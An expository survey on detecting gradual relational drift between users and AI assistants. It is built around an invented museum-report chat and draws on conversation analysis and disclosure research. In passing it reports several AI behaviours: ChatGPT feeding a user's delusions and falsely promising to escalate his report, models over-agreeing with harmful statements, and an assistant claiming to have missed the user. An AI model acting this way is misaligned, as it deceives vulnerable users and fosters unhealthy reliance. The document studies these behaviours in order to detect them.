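# Detecting gradual relational drift in conversations with AI systems

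## What relational drift is, with an example

Relational drift is a gradual change in how a person and an AI system relate to each other. It is visible across many messages but often not in any single one. For example, someone who first uses a chatbot for help with a spreadsheet may be telling it about a divorce two months later. The change can be welcome, harmless or harmful. It happens in companionship apps such as Replika and in general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. Lee, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) report in *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* that some users move from using ChatGPT as a tool to forming deeper social ties with it.

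Drift is hard to detect because the individual messages look fine. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a paper on governing humanlike AI, reviews cases that ended badly and finds that the individual replies were fluent, warm and "locally appropriate", and that the harm came from the sequence. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) calls harms of this kind "self-concealing", which is a reason not to wait for users to report them.

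In this invented conversation, a user preparing the annual report of a small museum writes twelve messages to an assistant over 31 days.

| No. | Day | The user's message | The assistant's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | "Can you cut this paragraph to about 100 words?" | Returns 96 words. |
| 2 | 1 | "Better. Is it 'comprised of' or 'composed of'?" | Recommends "composed of". |
| 3 | 4 | "I need something to call you, so you're Robin now. Robin, please fix these commas." | Accepts the name and fixes the commas. |
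| 4 | 8 | "The section on visitor numbers repeats itself. Which half should go?" | Picks the second half. |
| 5 | 8 | "Shorter title for the chapter on the roof?" | Offers three titles. |
| 6 | 13 | "I've told nobody else this, but I nearly quit in spring because I felt like a fraud. Anyway, does the foreword sound confident?" | Thanks the user for the trust, then suggests two edits. |
| 7 | 17 | "Put these references in alphabetical order." | Sorts them. |
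| 8 | 17 | "Is this email to the printer too blunt?" | Softens one sentence. |
| 9 | 24 | "Back from my week away. Did you miss me?" | Claims to have looked forward to the user's return. |
| 10 | 25 | "Turn this table into two sentences, please." | Writes two sentences. |
| 11 | 30 | "I was meant to see Dana tonight but I cancelled. I'd rather talk to you." | Welcomes the chance to talk and asks about the day. |
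| 12 | 31 | "Last proofread before we print?" | Corrects four typos. |

The user names the assistant in message 3, confides something in message 6, asks whether it missed them in message 9, and puts off a friend to talk to it in message 11. Each of these is a relational cue, an observable feature of a message that bears on the relationship. The other eight messages are only about editing. None of the four cues means much alone. Message 9 may well be a joke, and *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, points out that people name their cars too.

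A turn is one message by one party, and an exchange is a turn and the reply to it, so the table's 24 turns make twelve exchanges. A session is one continuous sitting. The table covers nine sessions, and in six of them the user writes only once. A trajectory is the path of some measured feature of the relationship over successive turns or sessions, and its shape depends on which feature one measures. Here the number of cues stays flat, with two in the first six messages and two in the last six, but the relationship reaches further into the rest of the user's life, from a nickname to a cancelled evening.

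### Rapport, reliance and overreliance

The change in this conversation might only be growing rapport, the sense of attention, warmth and coordination between people who get on well. Messages 3 and 9 fit that reading. A user can be very friendly with an assistant and still need it only for help with punctuation.

Emotional reliance means turning to an AI system for comfort or for help in managing feelings. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, studied conversations donated by users of the companion platforms Replika and Character.AI, and they hold that such reliance is not in itself a problem. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports a study in which nearly a third of adult users of generative AI had used it for emotional support, coping advice or similar help, as had almost half of those in severe psychological distress.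 A detector that raised an alarm whenever someone sought comfort would therefore flag many people who are doing nothing worrying.

Overreliance is reliance that has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the user's own judgment. It is hard to say where it begins. Nguyen and colleagues contrast this with research on AI-assisted decisions, where the line is fairly clear because a person over-relies when they accept a wrong output. Comfort can't be wrong in that way, and any limit on its amount would be arbitrary, so they look for qualitative signs instead, such as trouble disengaging, leaving important judgments to the system, or putting the AI relationship ahead of human ones. Message 11 shows a trace of the last sign, but it happened only once, and we know nothing about Dana.

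Nguyen and colleagues also distinguish overreliance from relational harm, meaning bad consequences that arise within or through the relationship. Of 114 conversations, 63.2% contained at least one of 14 behaviours they consider relevant to overreliance, while 10.5% contained observable harm. The 63.2% is not a rate of overreliance, because the most frequent behaviour was sharing one's private life, which is all that happens in message 6, and the researchers caution that no single behaviour establishes dependence.

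Clinical terms such as "attachment" and "addiction" need even more care. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies, led by the psychologists Onour Impram and Attila Szabo. They concluded that people do form meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots, but that the studies do not show attachment in the psychological sense, which requires wanting to stay close to the figure, turning to it in distress, using it as a secure base from which to explore, and suffering when separated from it. The studies did not establish a distinct behavioural addiction either.

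Companies use these words differently. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*, OpenAI now treats "emotional reliance", meaning unhealthy or exclusive attachment, as a safety risk. Nguyen and colleagues would call this overreliance.

### The user's drift and the assistant's

Either the user or the AI can change over the course of a relationship. In the museum conversation, the AI's first reply is 96 words of edited prose. In the ninth it claims a feeling, and in the eleventh it welcomes the evening's talk but doesn't mention Dana. If the provider had switched to a warmer model on day 20, the user's later messages might be a response to the new model more than a sign of their own growing attachment. This could happen in practice, since Lee and colleagues found that model updates can derail a companion's behaviour. They also found that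 users write standing instructions, or move to another platform, to get the old behaviour back. OpenAI has said it is working to strengthen safeguards in long conversations.

One way to separate changes in the user from changes in the assistant is to hold one side constant and observe the other. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) held the assistant constant in randomised trials with 3,532 people. They set how strongly it sought a relationship by using steering vectors, which adjust a model's internal activity to turn a trait up or down. Over four weeks, people came to enjoy the relationship-seeking versions less, but their markers of attachment and their intention to seek AI companionship in future increased. A detector that tracked only how pleased users sounded could therefore miss the growing attachment or register it as a decline.

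*CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots, does the reverse. A second language model plays the user, following instructions that escalate between early, middle and late turns, from appreciation "beyond the chatbot's usefulness" to treating the chatbot as one of the most important relationships in the user's life. The benchmark measures how far the chatbot under test reinforces this escalation. Each design examines only one side of the relationship, while in a real transcript both sides respond to each other.

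### Five proposed stages

Recent work sometimes describes the user's side as a series of stages. Picano and Niyato (2026), in *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI*, who built a simulation on the scheme, list five:

1. practical use;
2. attributing thoughts and feelings to the system;
3. adapting one's behaviour to the social role the system seems to have;
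4. emotional attachment that extends into daily life;
5. displacement of human relationships.

The stage is a hidden state, so a detector has to estimate it from cues. A single message may not reveal it: a user at any of the five stages could send message 12, a request for proofreading. Picano and Niyato look for four cues in each message: attributing an inner life to the system (as in message 9), treating it as a social counterpart (message 3), making vulnerable disclosures (message 6) and displacing human relationships (message 11). They model the assistant's choice of reply separately from the user's stage.

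They credit the stages to Maeda and Buening (2026), who call them the "inflection points" of "harm creep" in *Safety Theater in Anthropomorphic AI*. Maeda and Buening argue that the harms of humanlike AI are intensifications of its intended use, not malfunctions, and that these harms compound as attachment grows. Their paper is mainly an argument for outside accountability.

Much of the scheme appears earlier in Maeda and Quan-Haase's *When Human-AI Interactions Become Parasocial* (2024), where "parasocial" refers to one-sided ties such as those people form with celebrities. In their account, a user starts with a tool, projects agency onto it, and then takes up a matching role, such as patient to its therapist. They also use the term "role displacement", but in a different sense from the fifth stage. Their examples are students who rely on a chatbot instead of becoming writers themselves,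 and chatbots used in place of trained professionals. They barely discuss friends and partners. They describe the work as an exploratory search for theoretical alignments, to be tested later.

The five stages are a proposal, not an established sequence. Picano and Niyato found no public dataset that labels messages by stage, so they had a language model write 1,500 messages, and they say that validation on long-term data is still necessary. The review that Dolan describes suggests a wide spectrum of involvement rather than a single path. *CoMPASS* separates humanlike attribution, attachment and dependency and can switch each on without the others, which would make little sense if users had to pass through the first to reach the last. Even the museum conversation fits the stages badly, because the user confides in the assistant as one would in a friend (message 6) well before asking about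 its feelings (message 9).

The scheme is also slanted, because its stages are ordered by progress towards harm. It has no obvious place for a relationship that warms up and then settles, or for a user whom the assistant encourages to ring a friend. Finding out whether the stages occur in any set order would require following people over time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks, recommends studies that track AI use, human relationships and well-being together over time.

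### Who could do the detecting

The assistant is best placed to act because it writes the next reply. It has the text of the current session and whatever memory the provider keeps from earlier ones. With memory off, it sees message 11 without the nickname, the confidence or the question about being missed. Assistants are also unreliable about what they can do. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) examines more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks. The chatbot had fed Brooks's delusions of saving the world for nearly a month. When he wanted to report this, ChatGPT told him it would escalate the conversation for review inside OpenAI, which Adler counts among its false promises.

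A provider's monitoring software, which runs over stored conversations, can have all nine sessions with their dates, and other users' conversations for comparison. It has no record of what happened with Dana the next day. Human reviewers can read only a small fraction of conversations. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up. For its study of emotional use, OpenAI therefore analysed nearly 40 million interactions automatically, which also protected users' privacy, and surveyed some users about how they felt. The company knows that the relevant signals may be "spread across messages, or buried within otherwise ordinary conversations", but its current work on risks that only become clear over time covers only self-harm and harm to others.

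A researcher who studies conversations afterwards has hindsight and, with consent, can question the user. But the findings come too late to help that user, and the records are patchy. Nguyen and colleagues drew on a survey of 303 people, of whom 167 agreed to donate their chats and 130 supplied usable transcripts. Only 63 of those had usable timestamps. The median history among the 63 spanned two sessions and 0.1 days, or a little over two hours. The mean was 92 days because a few histories were very long, and only those can show drift over weeks.

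### How to score a detector

Suppose a per-message classifier, a program that scores each message against fixed categories, flags messages 3, 6 and 8. Two of the three flags are right, so its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 0.67. The classifier found two of the four real cues, so its recall, the share of real cues found, is 0.50. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall (twice their product divided by their sum), is 0.57.

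The base rate is how common the thing sought is in the population being watched. In the table it is four messages in twelve. In ordinary traffic it is far lower: Gizmodo reported OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages in a week indicate potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. (This does not contradict the survey in which a third of users had sought support, since that asked whether people had ever done so.)

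Precision depends heavily on the base rate. At OpenAI's rate, a million users would include 1,500 real cases. A detector that finds 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would find 1,200 of them and flag 9,985 other people, so its precision would be about 11%. On a test set with one real case for every four others, the same detector would have a precision of 95%. Nguyen and colleagues tested their detectors at that ratio to compare behaviours fairly, and they warn readers not to apply the precision and F1 figures to natural conditions.

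All of these measures assume that someone knows the right labels. An agreement score measures how much labellers agree beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. If one person marks messages 3, 6, 9 and 11 out of twelve and another marks 3, 6 and 11, they agree on eleven of the twelve, or 0.92. Given how often each of them marks a message, they would agree on 0.58 of the messages by chance. Cohen's kappa divides the gain over chance by the largest possible gain, (0.92 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), which gives 0.80.

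Krippendorff's alpha similarly measures agreement among any number of labellers. The median alpha for the overreliance behaviours in Nguyen and colleagues' study was 0.73. The lowest, 0.53, was for compulsively returning to the AI, which is central to what overreliance means. After discussion, the labellers confirmed one instance of this behaviour in 12,726 user turns, so even the 0.53 is based on very little evidence.

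## How people build closeness turn by turn in talk

In the museum conversation, all four relational cues come from the user. Whether a nickname or a shared secret brings two parties closer also depends on how the other party responds. Conversation analysts have studied such responses since the 1960s, and their work is relevant to what a detector should treat as its basic unit.

Conversation analysis is the study of how people get things done by talking. *Conversation Analysis* (1990), an overview of the field, traces it to the work Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson did together within sociology. Analysts record ordinary conversations, transcribe them in detail and look for the methods speakers use to understand each other. Mandelbaum and Pomerantz call this making "sense of sense-making", and their examples include how people take turns, invite each other to things and tell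 each other their troubles.

The transcripts are very detailed because small sounds can change what a turn does. Jefferson (2010) recalls learning to write down each part of a burst of laughter. Sacks had probably written "ha ha", but her transcript from about 1967 shows one person laughing first and two others joining in together, so a reader can tell who took up the joke and when.

### Paired actions and the next turn

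Many turns come in pairs. A question calls for an answer, a greeting for a greeting, and an offer for an acceptance or a refusal. Schegloff and Sacks, in *Opening up Closings*, call these adjacency pairs. The two turns come from different speakers, one directly after the other, in a fixed order, and the type of the first limits what can properly come second.

When a person replies, they show how they understood what the other speaker said and whether they are willing to go along with it. The other speaker can then check that understanding and correct it. *Conversation analysis and socially shared cognition* treats these chances for repair as part of the structure of ordinary talk and as how two people maintain a shared understanding of the world.

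Wording alone often doesn't show what a speaker is doing with a turn. Schegloff and Sacks point out that a sentence is an answer because it comes after a question, not because of its sound, grammar or meaning. "It's nearly midnight" is an answer when someone has asked the time, but when a guest says it to a host after a long evening, it is a hint that they want to leave. Similarly, saying goodbye closes a conversation if the speaker leaves room for a reply, but is angry or brusque if they don't.

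Replies are useful for detecting drift because an analyst can see in the transcript how the second speaker treated the first one's turn, without having to guess what the first one felt. But a reply shows only the second speaker's understanding of that turn, which may be wrong.

### Offering intimacy and answering the offer

The most detailed study of closeness in this tradition, Jefferson, Sacks and Schegloff's *Notes on laughter in the pursuit of intimacy*, is about rude remarks. It starts from the convention that people swear, speak crudely and say tactless things when they are relaxed with each other. By saying something improper to someone who isn't yet a close friend, a speaker can use this convention to treat the conversation as intimate and invite the other person to do the same. The other person then has to deal with that invitation, whatever they think of the remark.

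Jefferson and colleagues collected real answers to such remarks and arranged them from rejection to enthusiasm:

- Refusing: Rick answers Jo's use of the word "orgasmic" by pointing out that Jo said it, not he.
- Not responding: Ken makes a crude comparison about a jacket and gets silence, tries again, gets silence again, and then Louise changes the subject.
- Ignoring the improper part: Emma describes a bathtub offensively, and Lottie asks only about its colour.
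- Appreciating: the listener laughs or exclaims, but adds nothing of the same kind.
- Joining in: Daniel describes being sick on the drive home, and Arlene jokes about what that could have done to the new car.
- Escalating: in a training session for prison guards, recorded in 1963, one man tells a disgusting story and the next offers something worse.

Joining in is technically called affiliation. The researchers call the ordering hypothetical and perhaps arbitrary, but parts of it occur in sequence. In one example, Gene asks whether Maggie is avoiding him like the plague and adds that he isn't syphilitic. "I know you're not," Maggie replies, passing over the joke. Gene laughs, Maggie laughs too, and then she says she keeps running tests on him, repeating "I know you're not." Maggie first uses those words to sidestep Gene's invitation to join in, and a few seconds later uses them as part of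 accepting it.

Soon after that, Maggie gives a serious answer to the original question, and the laughter stops. In all three of their extended examples, Jefferson and colleagues found that one or both speakers ended the joking once the listener had joined in, so accepting one offer of closeness needn't lead to a bigger one. They suggest that both speakers settled for the closeness they had reached because a further contribution might have been an escalation, which the other person could refuse.

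Most of their chapter follows a single telephone call in which Lottie tells Emma five times about swimming naked at a friend's house.

| Minutes into the call | How Lottie mentions it | How Emma answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blurts it out when Emma asks about the pool | Laughs at how late they stayed up, pictures the moonlight, changes the subject |
| 11 | Works it into the story of her visit | Exclaims at the hour, calls the hostess cute, asks about the hostess's drinking |
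| 13 | Says only that they went swimming again | Calls it fun |
| 15 | Adds that they had no clothes on | Half shrieks, calls it exciting, changes the subject |
| 39 | Tells it as if for the first time | Tells a similar story of her own and says she has always liked swimming naked |

Lottie agreed and immediately went further, telling a cruder story about the pool's hot-water inlets. Emma laughed along in closely matched bursts and joked that she could picture the pair of them. But when Lottie supplied the details, Emma went back to calling the hostess cute, then uninhibited, and they dropped the subject. The call ended about two minutes later, and neither of them mentioned swimming again.

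A filter for sexual content might flag four of the five mentions and give them similar scores, but the main change over the 40 minutes was in Emma's responses. Counting laughs wouldn't have helped either, because Emma laughed at the first mention too. The researchers matched the start of that laugh to the words it overlapped, which let them argue that she was laughing at the late hour and not responding to the nudity. Lottie also changed her approach after each lukewarm answer. After the first mention, for instance, she made it clear that the hostess's husband had gone to bed. A detector that treated the five mentions as unrelated events would miss that they were successive attempts at the same thing.

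Jefferson and colleagues rely on a single telephone call, which is narrow evidence, and they hedge many of their readings with "may". Their basic point still holds, though. A bid for closeness has an effect only in combination with the response to it, so the smallest unit worth examining is a bid and its response.

### Telling a trouble and returning to business

People also become closer by telling each other their troubles. In *On the sequential organization of troubles talk in ordinary conversation*, Jefferson (1988) looked for a common structure in how people do this. The recordings she used for her papers on the subject cover failing marriages, failed exams, burglaries, a house fire, and worries about children, health and money.

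*Construction of Affiliation Through Troubles-Talk in Online Text Chat* (Park, 2016) summarises the six steps Jefferson proposed for troubles-talk: approach, arrival, delivery, work-up, a turn that hints at closing, and exit. The speakers start with ordinary business at some distance from each other, draw closer as the trouble comes out, reach a moment of intense intimacy, and then return to ordinary business. Jefferson called the sequence "vaguely orderly" because it was well formed in some conversations and distorted in others.

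Park illustrates the steps with a text chat between two friends, Matt and Evan, who are catching up on their medical training. Matt asks whether Ashley has graduated from law school. Evan answers, then types "btw" and announces that he and Ashley broke up on Monday. Matt says he is sorry to hear it and sorry he asked. Evan writes "haha", says it's fine, admits that it "sux" and says it was for the best. Matt says he understands, and Evan thanks him and asks what Matt did in Hawaii. The episode takes four minutes. Matt doesn't respond to the "haha" with laughter. Park, following Jefferson, explains that people who tell a trouble often laugh to make light of it, while the listener normally stays serious.

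Confiding a trouble and then returning to business is a normal, complete sequence, so a detector that counted every confidence as a step towards dependence would misclassify it. In message 6 of the museum conversation, the user goes through nearly the whole sequence at once. They confide that they felt like a fraud, then write "Anyway" and ask about the foreword before the assistant can respond. It would be more informative if, in later sessions that began with editing, the user confided something and did not return to the editing.

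Park also reports a distinction from Jefferson's work with John Lee between telling a trouble, where the focus is on the teller, and asking for advice, where the focus is on the problem. An assistant that responds to a confided trouble with a list of tips treats the user as asking for advice, which may hinder closeness even when the tips are kind.

A similar shift from practical talk to confiding happens between people who meet only for a task. In *Keeping ‘small talk’ small in healthcare encounters*, Benwell and McCreaddie studied nurses assessing patients before operations at a Scottish hospital. Nurse and patient usually moved easily between medical talk and chat, and both treated the chat as having limits. Occasionally, though, a patient's small talk grew into personal disclosure and an account of their troubles. This suggests that confiding during a practical task isn't unique to chatbot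 users.

### Showing which relationship one is in

Strangers have to establish what they can talk about. In a 1999 book on getting acquainted, the linguist Jan Svennevig described a recurring sequence. One person asks a question that invites the other to present themselves, the other answers with something about their background, and the first then acknowledges the answer, asks for more, or offers something matching about themselves. The third move is where the two can begin to find common ground. An assistant can ask the questions without limit, but it has no background of its own to offer in return. (Experiments have measured the effects of matched self-disclosure directly.)

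People who know each other show it by leaving out what the other already knows. Matt writes "ashley" with no surname or explanation because he and Evan both know who she is. Drawing on work by Anita Pomerantz and Jenny Mandelbaum, Park argues that the two men act as friends, and make their friendship relevant, by doing what friends do, in this case catching up on each other's exams and placements. *Forgetfulness as an Interactive Resource* (1987) gives a subtler example, in which Mike breaks off a story about a television programme to ask for the name of a guest. By turning to someone who shares the knowledge, a speaker in Mike's position can show everyone present that the two of them are a couple.

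Message 11 contains an easily overlooked cue of this kind. The user writes "I was meant to see Dana tonight" without saying who Dana is, as people do with someone who knows their friends. Interpreting this requires checking the history. If Dana has never come up before, the user is treating the assistant as a closer acquaintance than the record supports, but if the assistant's memory includes earlier talk about Dana, the user has no need to explain the name.

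Openings and closings give similar evidence. Schegloff and Sacks observe that people treat the first proper topic of a conversation as the reason for it ("he called to tell me that..."). They will even delay news to keep it from coming first. In the museum conversation, the user opens seven of the nine sessions with work on the report, counting message 3, where the user goes straight from the nickname to some commas. The other two sessions, on days 24 and 30, open with the relationship, and no work follows. Session openings are easy to find automatically, though nine sessions are too few to establish a trend.

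People end a conversation together. A speaker who just stops talking seems offended, so people prepare the ending with a "well" or an "OK" that adds nothing. The other person can then raise anything still unsaid or reply with another "OK", after which both can say goodbye. In one transcript of 85 pages, Schegloff and Sacks found the first such opportunity on page 20. Users of an assistant can leave without any of this, as the museum user does every time. If a user began to take careful leave of the assistant, that would be a cue. An assistant's habit of answering "OK, thanks" with a new question would also be a cue, because it prolongs a conversation the user may be ready to end.

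### Messages 3 and 9 with different replies

In message 3 the user names the assistant Robin and asks it to fix some commas. If the assistant fixes the commas without mentioning the name, it ignores the relational part of the message, and the name remains a habit of the user's that may or may not last. If it writes, "Robin it is! And what shall I call you?", it accepts the name and makes an offer of its own by asking for a name to call the user. The user's words are the same in both cases, but only the second reply moves the relationship along. The reply in the original table, which accepts the name and fixes the commas, falls between the two.

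Message 9, "Back from my week away. Did you miss me?", is more delicate because it may be a joke. The assistant could answer, "Welcome back! I don't notice time between our chats, so no. Did you get some rest?" This shares the user's good mood without claiming to have missed them. Or it could answer, "Every single day. It was lonely here." That could pass as a joke in return if the user was joking, but if they half meant the question, it confirms that the assistant has feelings about their absence.

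The user's next message helps decide between these readings. A user who writes "Ha, very good. Now, the foreword" is treating the reply as banter, while one who writes "I missed you too" is taking it seriously and going further. A detector should therefore read at least three turns: the offer, the reply and the user's response to that reply. In the museum conversation, the user's next message, sent a day later, is a two-sentence request for a table. The user might simply be returning to business, as speakers did after joking in Jefferson and colleagues' examples. The request doesn't show that the user has cooled, and message 11 follows five days later.

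### Whether such practices can be counted

A working detector has to count things, and many conversation analysts distrust counting, partly because they are interested in single cases. *Analyzing Single Episodes of Interaction* (Schegloff, 1987) is devoted to one utterance in its setting, on the view that a single episode is "a basic locus of social order" that social analysis has to be able to explain. The number of cases an analyst needs also depends on the practice. Schegloff and Sacks thought that a few examples of "hello" could stand for thousands because greetings are so standardised, but that a few examples could not cover the many ways people work towards a goodbye.

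In a 1993 article, Schegloff set out the objection to counting how often people do something in conversation. If someone measures sociability in laughs per minute, minutes are the wrong denominator, because laughter is relevant at some points in a conversation and out of place at others. A low figure might mean that the speaker was unsociable or that nobody said anything funny. For a sound count, researchers need to establish where the practice could relevantly have occurred, what counts as an instance (including other ways of doing the same job), and in what kind of talk the comparison makes sense.

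In 2015, Tanya Stivers argued for formal coding, which means sorting talk into categories. She accepted that coding loses detail, but considered it compatible with conversation analysis if researchers first study individual cases closely and draw the categories from them. They can then investigate what no single case could show, such as whether a practice is more common in some relationships than in others.

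Park's count gives some support to both sides. Park had 35 hours of text chat between one man and his close friends, written between 2007 and 2014. Of these, 13 hours contained talk about troubles. The listener responded supportively in 11 of the 13 and unsupportively in the other two. This suggests that the human preference for sympathy carries over into text. But the count measures hours rather than opportunities to respond, so one long, sympathetic evening would outweigh several quick brush-offs.

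The same problem arises in the museum conversation. The assistant takes up a relational cue in four of twelve exchanges, but the user offered only four cues, so it takes up all of them. If it had ignored the nickname and gently declined to say it had missed the user, the number of user cues per message would be the same, but uptake would fall to two out of four. For a detector, then, Schegloff's objection is mostly about what to divide by. Stivers's condition is harder to meet, because it requires close study of how people make and answer such offers with assistants before the coding begins.

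### What carries over to an assistant

Text chat lacks much of what these analysts worked with. Park notes that it has no tone of voice, that each message arrives complete, and that the reader can't murmur encouragement while the writer is still typing. Friends make up for this with emoticons, spelling and punctuation. Matt, for example, ends his message of sympathy with three dots. Friends also type at the same time, so an answer may appear several lines below its question. In chat with an assistant, the two parties normally alternate, so it is easy to pair each message with its reply.

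A bigger loss is that an assistant can't refuse a move toward closeness by staying silent, because it replies to nearly everything. After Daniel said that he had been sick, there was a one-second pause, and he then gave a milder description of how ill he had felt. Jefferson and colleagues interpret the milder description as a response to the lack of reaction. An assistant can still ignore part of a message, which is easy when users put the relational part next to a task, as in messages 3 and 6.

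Assistants also seldom turn down an offer. Couper-Kuhlen, following an earlier paper by Stivers, distinguishes two ways of cooperating with someone who is telling a story. Alignment means playing the listener's part, for instance by not interrupting. Affiliation means supporting the teller's feelings about what happened. An assistant aligns almost automatically, so the fact that it answered gives a detector little information. Whether it affiliates varies more, but it tends to agree. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that language models often over-agree with users to avoid conflict, even when the user says something harmful.

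An assistant that readily sympathises with troubles is behaving much as people do, if Park's friends are typical. The contrast is sharper for other offers of closeness. Emma held Lottie off for most of 40 minutes, and Lottie told her cruder story only after Emma had joined in. If an assistant joins in at the first attempt every time, a user could go through the same steps much faster and without ever meeting reluctance. This is an inference from human talk and would need testing. An assistant's warm reply would also be weak evidence about the particular user, since another user would probably have received the same warmth. What the user does after that reply is better evidence about them.

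Recent research on AI dialogue has studied these questions with methods other than conversation analysis. Deng and colleagues had a language model play users with set personalities, drawn from 298 dialogues that mostly involved ethical difficulties. In each conversation, the simulated user moved through five phases, from mild confusion to blame, a direct challenge to the assistant and finally weary self-justification. The chatbots generally stayed polite, but they became more likely to fail as the emotion rose, sometimes by moralising rigidly and sometimes by letting empathy displace responsibility. These results support looking at whole sequences of turns, but they are only indirect evidence about closeness, because the simulated users were provoking the assistant, not becoming fond of it.

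Kihara (2026), in *Relational Structure in Motion*, studied one person's long-running conversations with AI systems through a self-documented archive. In April 2025, a reply described an unnamed background "structure". The person addressed it directly and, that same day, brought the episode into another conversation, where it became "Structure-san". Two months later, some replies seemed different in a way the person couldn't identify. The person gave this difference the old name and went on to treat it as a distinct partner. Kihara concludes that the wording of an utterance doesn't always reveal its present function, which may depend on where the utterance came from. A single self-documented case can't establish how often this happens, but it does show what could become of a name like Robin, which began as a convenience on day 4. A detector that reads only the latest session would have no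 basis for flagging that name.

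## Measurable signs: disclosure, style matching and forms of address

A detector that follows a relationship through months of conversation needs features it can score in every session. Social psychologists and sociolinguists have proposed several for conversations between people, including how much the speakers reveal about themselves, how alike their wording becomes and what they call each other. These features tend to change as people grow closer, but each can also change for other reasons.

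### Disclosure

In *Social Penetration* (1973), the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor described how relationships develop as people tell each other more about themselves. The breadth of this disclosure is how many areas of life a person talks about and how much they say about each, and its depth is how private the matter is. New acquaintances usually discuss a few safe topics, then more of them, and only slowly, if ever, talk about their fears and shame. They continue to open up while the benefits seem to outweigh the drawbacks, and may withdraw when that changes.

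Breadth and depth need separate scores. A user who tells an assistant about lunch, football and the commute adds breadth but very little depth. Message 6 in the museum conversation, about feeling like a fraud, is fairly deep but concerns only work.

*The Experimental Generation of Interpersonal Closeness* (Aron, Melinat and colleagues, 1997) showed that a script of escalating disclosure can make strangers feel close in 45 minutes. About 50 pairs of students received slips of paper, each with a question or a small task. One partner read the slip aloud, and both then answered the question or did the task. The slips came in three sets, each more personal than the last, and everyone changed sets every 15 minutes, so even slow pairs reached the most personal one. Some pairs instead got slips that called only for small talk. On a seven-point scale, students rated their closeness at an average of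 4.06 after the personal tasks and 3.25 after the small talk. The difference is 0.88 standard deviations, which psychologists consider large.

In two further experiments, Aron and colleagues varied whether partners had similar attitudes, whether they expected to like each other and whether closeness was the stated goal. None of these factors made a significant overall difference, so the effect seems to come from the tasks. But some tasks involved more than disclosure (in one, participants told their partner what they liked about them), so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of disclosure.

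Aron and colleagues asked whether the closeness was real and answered "Yes and no". They thought it felt much like closeness in ordinary relationships, but they considered the procedure unlikely to produce loyalty, dependence or commitment. By the same reasoning, one intense evening with an assistant could raise a disclosure score to its maximum without making the user any more reliant on it.

Nancy Collins and Lynn Miller pooled the research on disclosure and liking in 1994 and found three separate effects. People like those who confide in them, confide more in people they already like, and come to like people they have confided in. The last effect might occur even with a partner that reveals nothing, as is normal for an AI assistant.

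In *Taking turns*, Sprecher, Treger and colleagues (2013) had some pairs of strangers alternate between asking and answering. In the other pairs, one person did all the disclosing before they swapped roles. The pairs who alternated liked each other more, even after both partners in the other pairs had disclosed. Sprecher and Treger found a similar result in *The benefits of turn‐taking reciprocal self‐disclosure in get‐acquainted interactions* (2015), especially after the first of two interactions.

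### The reciprocity index

Oh, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport*, measured this kind of give and take in chatbot transcripts. Their reciprocity index is the chance that a user makes a deep disclosure straight after a deep one by the chatbot, minus the chance that the user does so after a shallower turn:

R = P(deep user turn | deep chatbot turn just before) − P(deep user turn | shallower chatbot turn just before)

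A value of zero means that the depth of the chatbot's turn makes no difference to what the user reveals next. GPT-4o scored each turn for depth from 0 to 3. A turn with nothing about the speaker got 0, a plain fact such as a job got 1, a personal difficulty told with some feeling got 2, and a crisis or another highly intimate matter got 3. Oh and colleagues counted scores of 2 and 3 as deep.

In the final sample, 170 people discussed their own career worries with one of three chatbots. The first had no persona. The second had instructions to mention brief feelings and preferences "of its own". The third played a fictional person who had been through a similar worry, and the participant chose this person from five candidates.

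| Chatbot | Deep user turns after a deep chatbot turn | After a shallower one | Index | User's average depth (0–3) | User's rating of the bond (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | no cases | 0.377 | undefined | 0.90 | 2.89 |
| Generic disclosure | 0.425 | 0.454 | −0.029 | 1.11 | 3.25 |
| Matching persona | 0.620 | 0.249 | +0.371 | 0.78 | 4.26 |

People who talked to the matching persona had the highest index and felt the strongest bond, but on average they disclosed the least. So in this study, the index was a better indicator of felt closeness than the amount of disclosure. Their index was high partly because they revealed so little after the persona's shallower turns.

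The index is based on few cases. The averages and spreads that Oh and colleagues report imply that neither disclosing chatbot made more than about 40 deep disclosures across all its conversations. They also point out that choosing the persona may itself have increased the participants' sense of rapport.

The index may be impossible to calculate for an ordinary assistant. The chatbot without a persona made no deep disclosures, so there was nothing to compare. The assistant in the museum conversation offers nothing personal until its ninth reply, and one case is not enough to estimate a probability.

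People also don't always reciprocate disclosure. In *From Small Talk to Rapport* (Pineda, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), 50 people sorted pipe fittings for about 17 minutes beside a robot arm that made small talk. One version of the robot talked about made-up past experiences, and the other kept personal details to a minimum. People disclosed more to the reserved robot and felt better coordinated with it.

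In *Dialoging Resonance*, Liang, Shi and colleagues (2021) found more reciprocity when 372 people talked with a text chatbot about films and the pandemic. Users disclosed at a higher level when the chatbot expressed emotions throughout than when it kept to facts or opinions. The difference in reciprocity may simply be because an invented past seems odd in an industrial arm. Whatever the reason, designers of a detector can't assume that users will disclose more when an assistant does.

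### Scoring disclosure, and what else produces it

Some earlier programs scored disclosure by vocabulary. *Enhancing Self-Disclosure In Neural Dialog Models By Candidate Re-ranking* (Soni, Cowan and Wade, 2021) used a scheme in which words such as "I" and "my" help to identify medium disclosure, and a list of keywords helps to identify sensitive disclosure. In the museum conversation, searching for "I" and "my" would find messages 3, 6, 9 and 11, which are exactly the four relational cues. This match is luck, since the same rule would also flag "I need this by five".

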